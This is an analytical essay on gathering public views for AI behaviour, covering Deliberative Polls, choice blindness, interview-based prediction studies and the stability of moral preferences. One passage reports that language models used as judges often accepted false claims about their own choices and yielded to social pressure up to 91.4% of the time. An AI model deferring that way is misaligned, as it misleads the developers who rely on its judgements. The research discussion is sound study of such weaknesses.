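Fishkin objects that pairwise ratings and values interviews both draw on whatever people already know. This objection is strongest on subjects where people haven't yet formed a considered view. If Tom has never wondered whether chatbots should give advice about abortion, he can still tick a box or tell an interviewer about his sister. But he hasn't heard from a doctor, or from anyone who thinks chatbots shouldn't give such advice, and either might change his mind.

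*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. A voter has one opinion among millions, so studying tax policy for a month would almost certainly change nothing. When people talk about politics, they mostly talk to people who agree with them. A chatbot user likewise has little reason to work out what companies should do with saved conversations, since nobody will ask her.

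### How a Deliberative Poll works

Deliberative Polling gives a small sample of the public the time and motivation that most people lack. In a group of a dozen, one person's opinion counts for something. A full Deliberative Poll goes like this:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it, as an ordinary pollster would.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views has checked it for accuracy and balance.
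3. The organisers divide participants at random into small groups. A moderator takes each group through the arguments without hinting at his or her own opinion.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in private.
6. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and has no discussions.

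The control group shows how much opinion would have changed anyway, for example because of the news. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies work towards a joint recommendation, and some AI tools now draft statements for a group to agree on. Participants in Deliberative Polling make no group decision and take no show of hands, so someone can spend the whole weekend without contradicting anybody and still vote as she likes at the end.

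### America in One Room

America in One Room brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend of deliberation in September 2019, while 844 others served as the control group. The event covered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

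Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. Some of the changes were enormous:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
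| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group hardly changed. Deliberation didn't change opinions on every proposal, though. Neither party's average shifted by more than a quarter of a point on repealing the estate tax or on taxing capital gains like wages.

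The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. In 20 cases the parties either converged significantly more than they did in the control group or ended up on the same side. The gap sometimes shrank even when one party moved away from the other's starting position. On admitting fewer refugees, the Democratic average fell from 3.30 to 2.39, but the Republican average fell further, from 7.05 to 4.72.

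People who began at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen without any deliberation, because someone at 10 can only stay there or move down. But they moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same extremes.

Participants also came to like the other party better. On a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings stayed about the same. Participants gave their final answers just before leaving the hotel, after three days with the same small group, so they may have been thinking of the likeable members of the other party in their group rather than of that party in general.

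It is also easy to overstate how deeply people considered each proposal. Group sessions lasted 90 minutes. If each of the five subjects got one session, a group had under ten minutes per proposal, or about 45 seconds for each of its 13 or so members. The expert panels added time, but people spent most of it listening.

### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. Each person's answers on the 26 proposals were averaged into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. Participants' scores had moved most of the way back to where they started, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

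Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for consulting the public, because the purpose was to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, before participants go back to their usual friends and news. That is reasonable if a government or company wants a recommendation, but less reassuring if a developer wants to know what will satisfy its users, who will hold their ordinary opinions when they use the chatbot.

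But just before the 2020 election, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their political opinions worth listening to. The difference was concentrated among people whose policy views were moderately left of centre from the start, so deliberation may have helped them vote in line with views they already held.

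If so, deliberation can affect what guides a choice even after the opinions it produced have faded. The researchers found no sign that uneven dropout caused the gap, and the two groups judged the government's handling of the pandemic similarly. But a 24-point difference a year after one weekend is surprisingly large, and I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

### Asking the public about AI

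Meta used the same method in October 2023 to ask how AI chatbots should behave. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted people who had stayed quiet.

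The researchers subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes. In Brazil, for example, participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.06 points on the 0–10 scale. The control group's support rose by 0.09, so the estimated effect was a fall of 1.15. The table shows this estimate for some of the proposals on which support changed most and for two on which it didn't change significantly anywhere. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

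| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't told | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Help with relationships only if the other person knows | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
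| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | +0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.09 |

Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 estimates were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation probably changed some opinions, though mostly by less than a point. Fishkin and his colleagues expect deliberation to move people most when they have heard only one side for years, which is how Fishkin explains the larger shifts in Dallas. That may also explain the smaller shifts here, since few people had spent years hearing one side about chatbot memory.

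Some individual results are less reliable than they look. In Germany, about half of the rise on national organisations came from a 0.53 fall in the control group's support. The German participants and control group also differed significantly at the start on 13 of the 36 proposals. In the United States, more than a third of the fall in support for using conversations secretly also occurred in the control group.

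The forum's results support the claim that many people start without a view. The share of German participants who didn't know whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy replies over inoffensive ones fell from 19.2% before deliberation to 5.3% afterwards. It is less clear that their new views were well informed. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 39.5% to 60.0%, but only 24.4% of American participants could say what kind of data language models train on, up from 19.5%. The briefing contained the answers to both questions.

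Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part and finished the second survey, compared with 74% of those invited to the control groups. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for other differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who aren't.

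AI companies have kept using the method. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, with the involvement of Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to riskier uses if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture, preferably by asking them instead of guessing from their location or language. These views, held at the end of the forum, don't by themselves show that deliberation led people to them.

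The companies also had commercial reasons to take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised them better "product market fit" as well as users' trust. These motives don't make the answers wrong, but a sponsor can shape a consultation through the questions. In Meta's 2023 forum, participants considered how chatbots should behave and how people should be able to use them, but no proposal covered whether companies should offer chatbots at all.

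A month before the industry forum, the Stanford lab held a deliberation on proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. If half of the Colorado sample supports a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for the national sample. A sample of 52 is large enough to detect a swing like the one on immigration in Dallas, but too small to detect most differences between Coloradans and everyone else.

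### Is it the briefing or the discussion?

A developer could easily brief Tom before he rates two replies or talks to an interviewer. Bringing him together with a dozen strangers is much harder, so it matters which part of the process changes people's minds.

These events can't show which part of a Deliberative Poll changes opinions, because participants got every part and the control groups got none. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2010 and 2020, that separated the parts. People who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. On this evidence, giving Tom a balanced leaflet wouldn't change his opinion much.

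One possible reason is that people don't read leaflets very carefully. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgements or have others evaluate them. A small group creates that expectation, since anyone may ask you to explain your view. If that expectation explains the benefit of small groups, a developer might get part of the benefit by telling Tom that he will have to explain his choice to someone who disagrees.

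Some participants in the Meta forum may also have changed their minds because they tried a chatbot, which would be a good way to form an opinion but has little to do with discussion. The share who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys, depending on the country.

### Group polarisation and dominant speakers

In the best-known objection to group discussion, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he calls the "law of group polarisation". If most members favour a proposal, most of the arguments they hear will favour it too, and people may also change their position to fit in.

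In Deliberative Polling, the briefing and the experts supply arguments that a group might not come up with, and the private survey reduces the pressure to conform. The parties moved closer together in Dallas, which seems to show that this works.

Convergence between the parties doesn't rule out group polarization, because participants as a whole can still move towards an extreme. Averaged with equal weight for Democrats and Republicans, support for rejoining the trade agreement rose from 5.7 to 7.4, as Sunstein would predict. But on making undocumented immigrants go home first, the average fell from 5.6 to 3.9, and on the minimum wage it fell from 5.8 to 4.5. In both cases, participants on average went from slightly in favour to against, which his law doesn't predict. So moderated discussion doesn't simply amplify what people already think. A proper test would check whether each of the roughly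 40 small groups moved further in the direction it already leaned.

There is less evidence on whether dominant speakers swayed the group. More than 90% of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but a talkative participant could still have done so. If men dominated the discussions, for example, women's opinions might move towards men's. In Meta's forum, women's opinions did move this way in Spain on whether people should be able to use chatbots for romantic relationships. In Brazil, however, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be human-like nearly doubled, and in Germany a gap of about 20 points on offensive replies barely narrowed. This is some evidence against a general shift towards men's views, though the subgroups were small.

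A slanted briefing worries me more than a domineering participant, because it reaches every group, while the participant can sway only one group of 13. In Dallas, opinion on immigration became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants, although the organisers had tried to be balanced. The arguments sympathetic to immigrants may have been better, or the materials may have presented them better. Two teams with opposing politics could each write a briefing for the same event, and the organisers could then see whether groups given different briefings reached similar conclusions.

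### What this means for values interviews

Deliberative Polls show that people's answers can change a great deal after a few days of reflection. But these polls measure support for policies, and a person can change her mind about a policy without changing her values. Democrats who turned against the bond for newborns raised concerns about its cost and the national debt. One of them may have cared as much as before about giving poor children a fair start, and changed her vote only because she concluded that the bond was an expensive way to do it. Her values card would then have been the same before and after the poll.

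If deliberation changed people's opinions but not what they attend to, that would support the use of values interviews, because they would be recording something steadier than opinions. But deliberation could also change what people attend to. Many participants in Dallas had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose perspectives came up in the discussions. A man who had thought about immigration mainly in terms of who was following the rules might have started to notice what deportation does to a family, and his old values card would then be out of date. Policy ratings can't distinguish these two kinds of change, but values interviews before and after a Deliberative Poll could. They would add little time to an event that already takes up a weekend for several hundred people.

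Interviewers could also borrow a technique from the Meta forum, which asked about pairs of proposals that differed in one condition. After deliberating, 34.0% of American participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. If the user was told, 74.5% favoured it, and if the user could also delete the conversations, 78.0% did. Being told seems to matter far more to people than being able to delete the conversations. The comparison shows a criterion and roughly how much it counts, without anyone having to explain their reasons. It works only for conditions the organisers thought of, whereas an interview might uncover new ones to test.

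The interview doesn't include anyone who disagrees with Tom. MGE's chatbot can steer him in ways he doesn't notice, but it isn't meant to argue the other side. He meets other views when he judges other people's cards, but he can't question the people who hold them, and they can't ask him whether he has considered what it is like to be the girl. An interviewer could present Tom with the strongest objection to his card before he approves it. If he then changed the card, the developer would learn that the first version had depended on his not having heard the objection.

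## Do interviews reveal what guides a person's choices?

A values interview depends on Tom being able to say what he paid attention to when his sister asked him for advice. Psychologists have doubted for half a century that people can do this reliably. Some tampered with people's choices and then asked them to explain those choices. More recently, researchers have used interviews to predict what people will choose next, which is closer to what an AI developer needs to know.

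### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and they instead described differences that didn't exist.

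Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings. If Tom does the same, his card will describe what a supportive brother is supposed to notice, and he would probably endorse it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked why they had chosen the one they were now looking at. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later studies, experimenters reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People noticed between a third and a half of the changes, but some defended the opposite of what they had said.

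The swaps could also change what people wanted. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

There are good replies to some of this evidence. The stockings were identical, so any reason based on their quality was bound to be wrong. People also have little at stake when choosing between strangers' faces, whereas MGE asks about choices that mattered to them. This second reply is weaker against the experiments on moral questions, where people missed at least half of the changes made to their own stated views.

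Herbert Simon, whose work on search informs MGE's definition of a value, offers a better reply. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), he and Anders Ericsson argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task or just after it. Their reports are wrong mainly when a researcher asks for causes or asks too late. On this account, "What did you pay attention to?" is a much better question than "Why did you do it?" But MGE's interviewer may ask about an evening two years ago, and Tom would then have to reconstruct what he noticed.

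Researchers can also compare the weights people say they give to different attributes with the weights their choices imply. Suppose a woman chooses between many pairs of flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. Her choices show roughly how much extra rent she will pay for a shorter commute, and researchers can also ask her directly. Adam Morris and colleagues made such comparisons in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) and found that people often had accurate insight into how they chose. In earlier research, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that people could often pick out their own weights from a set that included other people's.

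These studies are the best evidence that people know what guides their choices. But the researchers supply the attributes in such studies, while Tom has to think of his own. The laddering studies of brands were also less encouraging. People's insight probably varies widely between kinds of choice, and nobody has measured it for the choices MGE asks about.

### Swapping people's votes on AI replies

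Wu tested whether choice blindness also affects the ratings that AI developers collect. In the first of three experiments, 50 people each judged 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of their choices, they saw a new page with the reply they had picked and were asked to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead presented the other reply as their choice. Participants objected to only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

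One participant picked a reply explaining that people associated Lucifer with the planet Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the reply the participant had rejected, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this rejected reply as specific and accurate.

Other justifications fitted the reply the person had actually picked, as if they remembered their reasons and barely looked at the page. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. People doing a paid task online have little reason to argue with the website, so they probably noticed some of the 91% of swaps that they didn't object to.

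The second experiment tested language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. Wu had 15 models choose between replies, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Some of those nine seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the models give only a choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% and three other models also did significantly worse, but six still rejected the claim almost every time.

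Social pressure worked much better than false reports. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said the other reply was better, the median model yielded 91.4% of the time. Most of these models are much weaker than today's best, but the result is a reason not to let one model write a values card and another approve it.

In the third experiment, Wu flipped some of the votes in a large set of human ratings and trained reward models on the result. Flipping about 16% of the votes halved the average score gap between better and worse replies for a small reward model, and flipping about 33% did so for a larger one. The usual quality check, which measures how often the reward model agrees with people about new pairs, barely changed. With 10% of the votes flipped, the small model's agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

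When Wu flipped the 30% of votes on the closest pairs, the reward model lost nearly all its ability to tell good replies from bad, but flipping the same number on clear-cut pairs left most of that ability intact. Wu then used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. With half of the votes flipped, the picks were no better than random, but the scores kept rising as the number of replies grew.

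The last result is unsurprising, because votes carry no information if half of them are flipped at random. The bigger difficulty is connecting the first experiment to the third. The website recorded people's real votes before it swapped the replies, and ordinary rating exercises don't include swaps. So people's failure to object to 91% of the swaps doesn't mean that 91%, or even 10%, of their votes were wrong.

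Choice blindness is still a problem for ratings, because someone who will defend either reply may not have had much of a preference. It is a more direct problem for stated reasons, because a person who gives a specific reason for picking a reply he rejected can't be describing what guided his choice. Wu found that justifications after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so an interviewer can't assume that a fluent, detailed answer is true.

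Values interviews may be less vulnerable because Tom knows far more about his sister than Wu's participants knew about Lucifer. Researchers could test this by replacing one attentional policy on his finished card with its opposite, then asking him to explain why the replacement matters to him.

### Predicting answers from an interview

Tom could be wrong about his reasons and still give useful answers. Perhaps he thinks he wants the girl to have a mentor because mentors are wise, when he really wants it because he remembers how lonely he was at her age. A developer can still use his card if he reliably prefers replies that help her find someone to talk to. Testing whether the card predicts which replies he prefers measures this usefulness directly.

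*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks a person questions and uses the answers to predict their judgements. In the paper's moral task, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking people when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented cases for the person to judge. One participant said it would be wrong to break into a closed shop if you could afford the bread, because you would damage the shop. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely they were to say yes to each.

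GPT-4 predicted people's views better with their answers to its questions than with no information about them. But with about 30 people in each group, Li and colleagues couldn't show that answering questions worked better than writing a paragraph about one's views. They also didn't compare GPT-4's predictions with the most common answer among participants. This matters because GPT-4 might learn from anyone's answers what most people think about stealing bread, without learning much about the individual.

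People also overestimated how much their own paragraphs covered. In the moral task, they rated coverage 5.4 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 4.8 afterwards. In another task, one person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A values card may have similar gaps, which Tom would discover only when he saw a reply his card didn't cover.

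Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used much longer interviews. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. A language model tried to predict each person's answers. These results come from a 2026 revision of the paper that uses a newer model:

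| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The first version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, not that it got 85% of the answers right. In the revised results, the equivalent figure for the interview is 87%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative that the interview closed half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, or 10.1 of 20.2 percentage points.

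That result shows that interviews contain information about individuals that demographic details don't. But the two-hour interviews predicted no better than a set of questionnaire answers. The survey also mostly asks for people's views, so the result is evidence that what people say in an interview predicts what they say on a questionnaire.

Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. These were the only choices with real money at stake. Giving the model interviews and survey answers didn't improve its predictions of how people played. Its average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 when it was given only demographic details. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21, so there was some room for improvement. The model predicted that people would play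 more like profit-maximisers than they did, and a better model might predict more accurately from the same interviews.

### Forty-six people and 25 dilemmas

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested how well interviews predict choices between competing values. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions, then three to five more based on the answers, and wrote a summary of the person. Participants next answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 then predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

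| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| Whole interview | 40.0% |
| Interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Using the whole interview improved prediction accuracy by 0.8 percentage points over knowing nothing about the person, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 4.1. A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is very unlikely. Tailored follow-up questions also made no clear difference. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-ups, predictions were 40.2% accurate with the tailored ones and 39.4% with the four fixed ones.

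Su and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to examine GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For each one, it searched the transcript for anything that would help a careful reader tell the person's choice from the alternatives. It found nothing for 85% of the errors. In the other 15%, GPT-5 had overlooked useful evidence, failed to connect separate passages or drawn the wrong conclusion. A second model, from a different company, found no useful evidence for 90.5% of the errors.

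Claude also judged the transcripts without seeing people's answers, to guard against hindsight. It found at least some relevant evidence for 52% of the pairings of person and dilemma, but only nine of the 782 pairings included an explicit statement about that kind of situation. Someone can say she values loyalty without saying what she would do when the same friend cancels for the fourth time. Where Claude found evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35% of the time. Guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48.3% of the same cases.

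Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits rather than the policies behind their decisions. Their evidence about traits is a little weak. GPT-5 had two guesses at each person's Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 personality types in a popular questionnaire. The tailored follow-ups raised its success rate from 32.6% to 54.3%, or from 15 people to 25. But its predictions on the Big Five, the personality measure that psychologists generally prefer, barely improved.

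People's answers to the dilemmas may also have been nearly impossible to predict. Each of five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two different ways, and participants took the same side in both versions only 32.6% of the time. Random answers would have matched about 29% of the time. Either the paired questions weren't equivalent, or people had no settled policy for an interview to discover. It is hard to tell which, because Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question twice.

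This study doesn't test values cards directly. Its interviewer had to cover ten psychological domains, including fears, coping with stress and the person's life story, but didn't ask what people had paid attention to in choices like the ones they were about to make. In MGE, Tom describes times when someone came to him for advice, and his answers are used for a chatbot that gives advice. Those answers should be more relevant evidence than what he says about his deepest fears.

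Su and colleagues similarly recommend short questions about past behaviour that resemble the decisions being predicted. Their four fixed follow-ups partly followed this approach. One asked people to name a rule they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. GPT-5 often cited the answers, but they didn't improve its predictions. So asking for stories isn't enough, and a defender of MGE has to show that its stories are close enough to the new choices to help predict them.

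### Does it help to ask about similar choices?

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed homeowners about windows and doors for a preregistered market research study, *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. An AI interviewer that asked its own follow-up questions spoke to 139 people, and another 154 answered fixed questions aloud. A language model then predicted how each person would react to advertisements they hadn't discussed. Both kinds of interview led to better predictions than demographic details alone. The follow-up questions drew out longer and deeper answers but didn't improve the predictions further.

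Telling the model how a person had responded to one similar task did improve its predictions of people's ratings. This is encouraging for pairwise ratings, since each of Tom's votes is a response to a task much like the next one. It is also mildly encouraging for values interviews, which ask about similar choices. But a story about his sister is less similar to a chatbot's reply than one advertisement is to another.

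Deng and colleagues also compared people's explanations with the model's and found that people relied more on quick, intuitive reactions, especially to images and videos, while the model reasoned more deliberately. A model that applies Tom's card could also be too deliberate, checking a reply against every attentional policy on the list when Tom would have been put off by the first sentence.

*Beyond Value Elicitation*, which drew moral profiles from a role-playing game about privacy, reports the highest accuracy. Its best model correctly predicted 81% of ten people's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. For example, it predicted that a man who had once fallen for a scam would refuse to give his date of birth to an online quiz. The model may have done so well because the game and the questions were both about privacy.

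But the researchers don't report how often the most common answer would have been right. If nearly everyone refuses to give personal details to an online quiz, it is easy to predict that any particular person will refuse. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on its instructions. When it had the same records of each player but no background on the game or how to interpret the records, it was right only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A result based on 100 predictions about ten people is too uncertain to set against the study of 46 people.

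These studies give some reason to think that questions predict choices better when they are closely related to those choices. The bread and privacy studies asked about one subject and then tested people on it. Su and colleagues asked about people's lives in general and had no success predicting their choices in the dilemmas. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, including how hard the choices were and what the researchers compared the predictions with.

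### Values inferred from ordinary conversation

An AI system could also try to learn people's values without interviewing them about values. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people chatted about their daily lives with a chatbot named Day, over an average of 24 days. A language model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

The resulting profiles correlated at about 0.58 with those from people's own questionnaire answers. On average, the model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. When participants compared charts of the two profiles without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one from their own answers. This is to be expected, because that chart summarised what they had already said about themselves.

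Of the five people who preferred the model's chart, one realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that the model's stronger answers suited her better. So a person's own report can also contain errors, which makes agreement with it an imperfect measure of whether an AI has understood them.

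The model's worst recurring error was to treat topics people hadn't mentioned as ones they didn't care about. One man had rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to think the model was right. Anyone who reads a values card as a complete list of a person's values would make the same mistake.

In the study's blind test of AI personas, participants rated answers that a model had written in their name. On a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), answers based on their chats averaged 77 and answers based on their questionnaires averaged 73. Answers based on random values still averaged 51, and answers meant to be the opposite of the person averaged 35. People could therefore tell answers based on their own chats or questionnaires from answers based on random values.

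However, people may recognise themselves in an answer without acting as it predicts. One woman rated her concern for nature at 5, while the model rated it at 2. She thought the gap was fair because she cares about nature but doesn't do much for it. The model's rating might better predict whether she would give up a flight, but this is untested because nobody followed up on what participants went on to choose.

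### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have collected values cards and pairwise ratings from the same people and used each to predict new choices. The MGE trial collected no ratings, and OpenAI's CoVal used no values interviews. A direct comparison would be fairly simple to run:

1. Each participant spends 15 minutes in a values interview and 15 minutes rating pairs of replies. Both cover the same messages, including the one from the Christian girl. The two sessions are a week apart, and half of the participants do the ratings first.
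2. A week later, participants choose between replies to new messages. Some are similar to the old ones, such as a message from a pregnant Muslim student. Others are quite different, such as one from a man whose father refuses to move into a care home.
3. A language model predicts these choices from the person's card, from their votes, and from both together.
4. Participants make some of the choices again a month later, so that the researchers know how consistent they are.

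The model should also make predictions from a stranger's card. If these are as accurate as predictions from Tom's own card, his card contains little that is specific to him. Predictions from the full transcript would show whether the card left out anything useful from the interview. Every method should also be more accurate than guessing the most common choice among the other participants. In the 46-person study, predictions from the interviews were no more accurate than that guess.

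The comparison would favour ratings in one respect, because the test consists of more pairs of replies. If Tom likes short replies, his votes will show it and help predict his later votes, but his card probably won't. The researchers could reduce this problem by matching the replies in length and tone. They could also ask Tom to write his own reply to a new message, then see whether judges who had never met him could use it to pick out his card from among five. The same judges could try to pick out his votes in the same way.

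Raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable people are. Suppose guessing the most common choice is right 60% of the time, and people repeat their own choices 80% of the time. A card that predicts 65% of choices correctly closes a quarter of that 20-point gap, and votes that predict 70% correctly close half of it.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If its results varied from person to person as much as those of Su and colleagues, about 110 participants would give it an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. Detecting a two-point difference with the same probability would take about 250, half as many as took part in the MGE trial.

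MGE's designers might object that they want to find out what a good reply looks like, and that Tom could easily pick a worse reply than his values recommend, for example because he is tired or hasn't read the longer reply to the end. To allow for this, the researchers could ask some participants to take their time and explain their choices to someone who disagrees. If Tom's card predicted his careful choices better than his hasty ones, that would support the designers' view. If it predicted neither better than a stranger's card did, it would be hard to claim that the interview had found what guides him.

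## Do people give the same answers when asked again?

Suppose Tom picks the church reply in March and the clinic reply in April. A developer needs some idea of why he changed before deciding whether to use the first vote, the second, or both.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

Tom may have been careless. If he clicked at random while watching television, his clicks will favour each reply about equally, and with enough votes they won't change which reply wins. If 70% of people prefer the church reply but one vote in ten is a random click, the church reply still wins with 68% of the votes. A developer who knows the error rate can work back to 70%.

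He may have found the choice hard. If he cares about the girl having a mentor almost exactly as much as he cares about her independence, something trivial can change his answer. With enough votes, the developer might learn that he picks the church reply 52% of the time. His opinion is that the two replies are nearly tied, and the average doesn't reveal a clearer opinion that was hidden by noise. A developer who records only the winning reply loses the information that it was close.

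People may answer differently the second time because the wording has changed. If most people become more sympathetic to the clinic reply when the girl writes "end my pregnancy", their votes shift in the same direction, and collecting more votes won't reduce the skew.

Or Tom may have learned something, perhaps from a friend who told him how her church had treated her when she was pregnant. If he picked the church reply ten times before that conversation and the clinic reply ten times after it, he picked each reply 50% of the time. That makes him look undecided, even though his answers were consistent both before and after the conversation.

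Only carelessness, then, is random noise that averaging removes. Treating the other three the same way throws away information or builds in a bias.

### Choosing who gets a kidney, ten times over

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

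In one of the harder pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependant, has waited seven years and could work 20 more hours a week. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

The researchers counted how often people departed from their own more common answer. On uncontroversial pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, this happened 1% of the time or less. On controversial pairs, the researchers report a rate of around 10% to 18%, though the averages for individual pairs run only from 10% to 14%. This way of counting makes people look fairly consistent, since even someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would depart from their more common answer only about 41% of the time. Judging by the averages and spreads in the larger study, two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair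 would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

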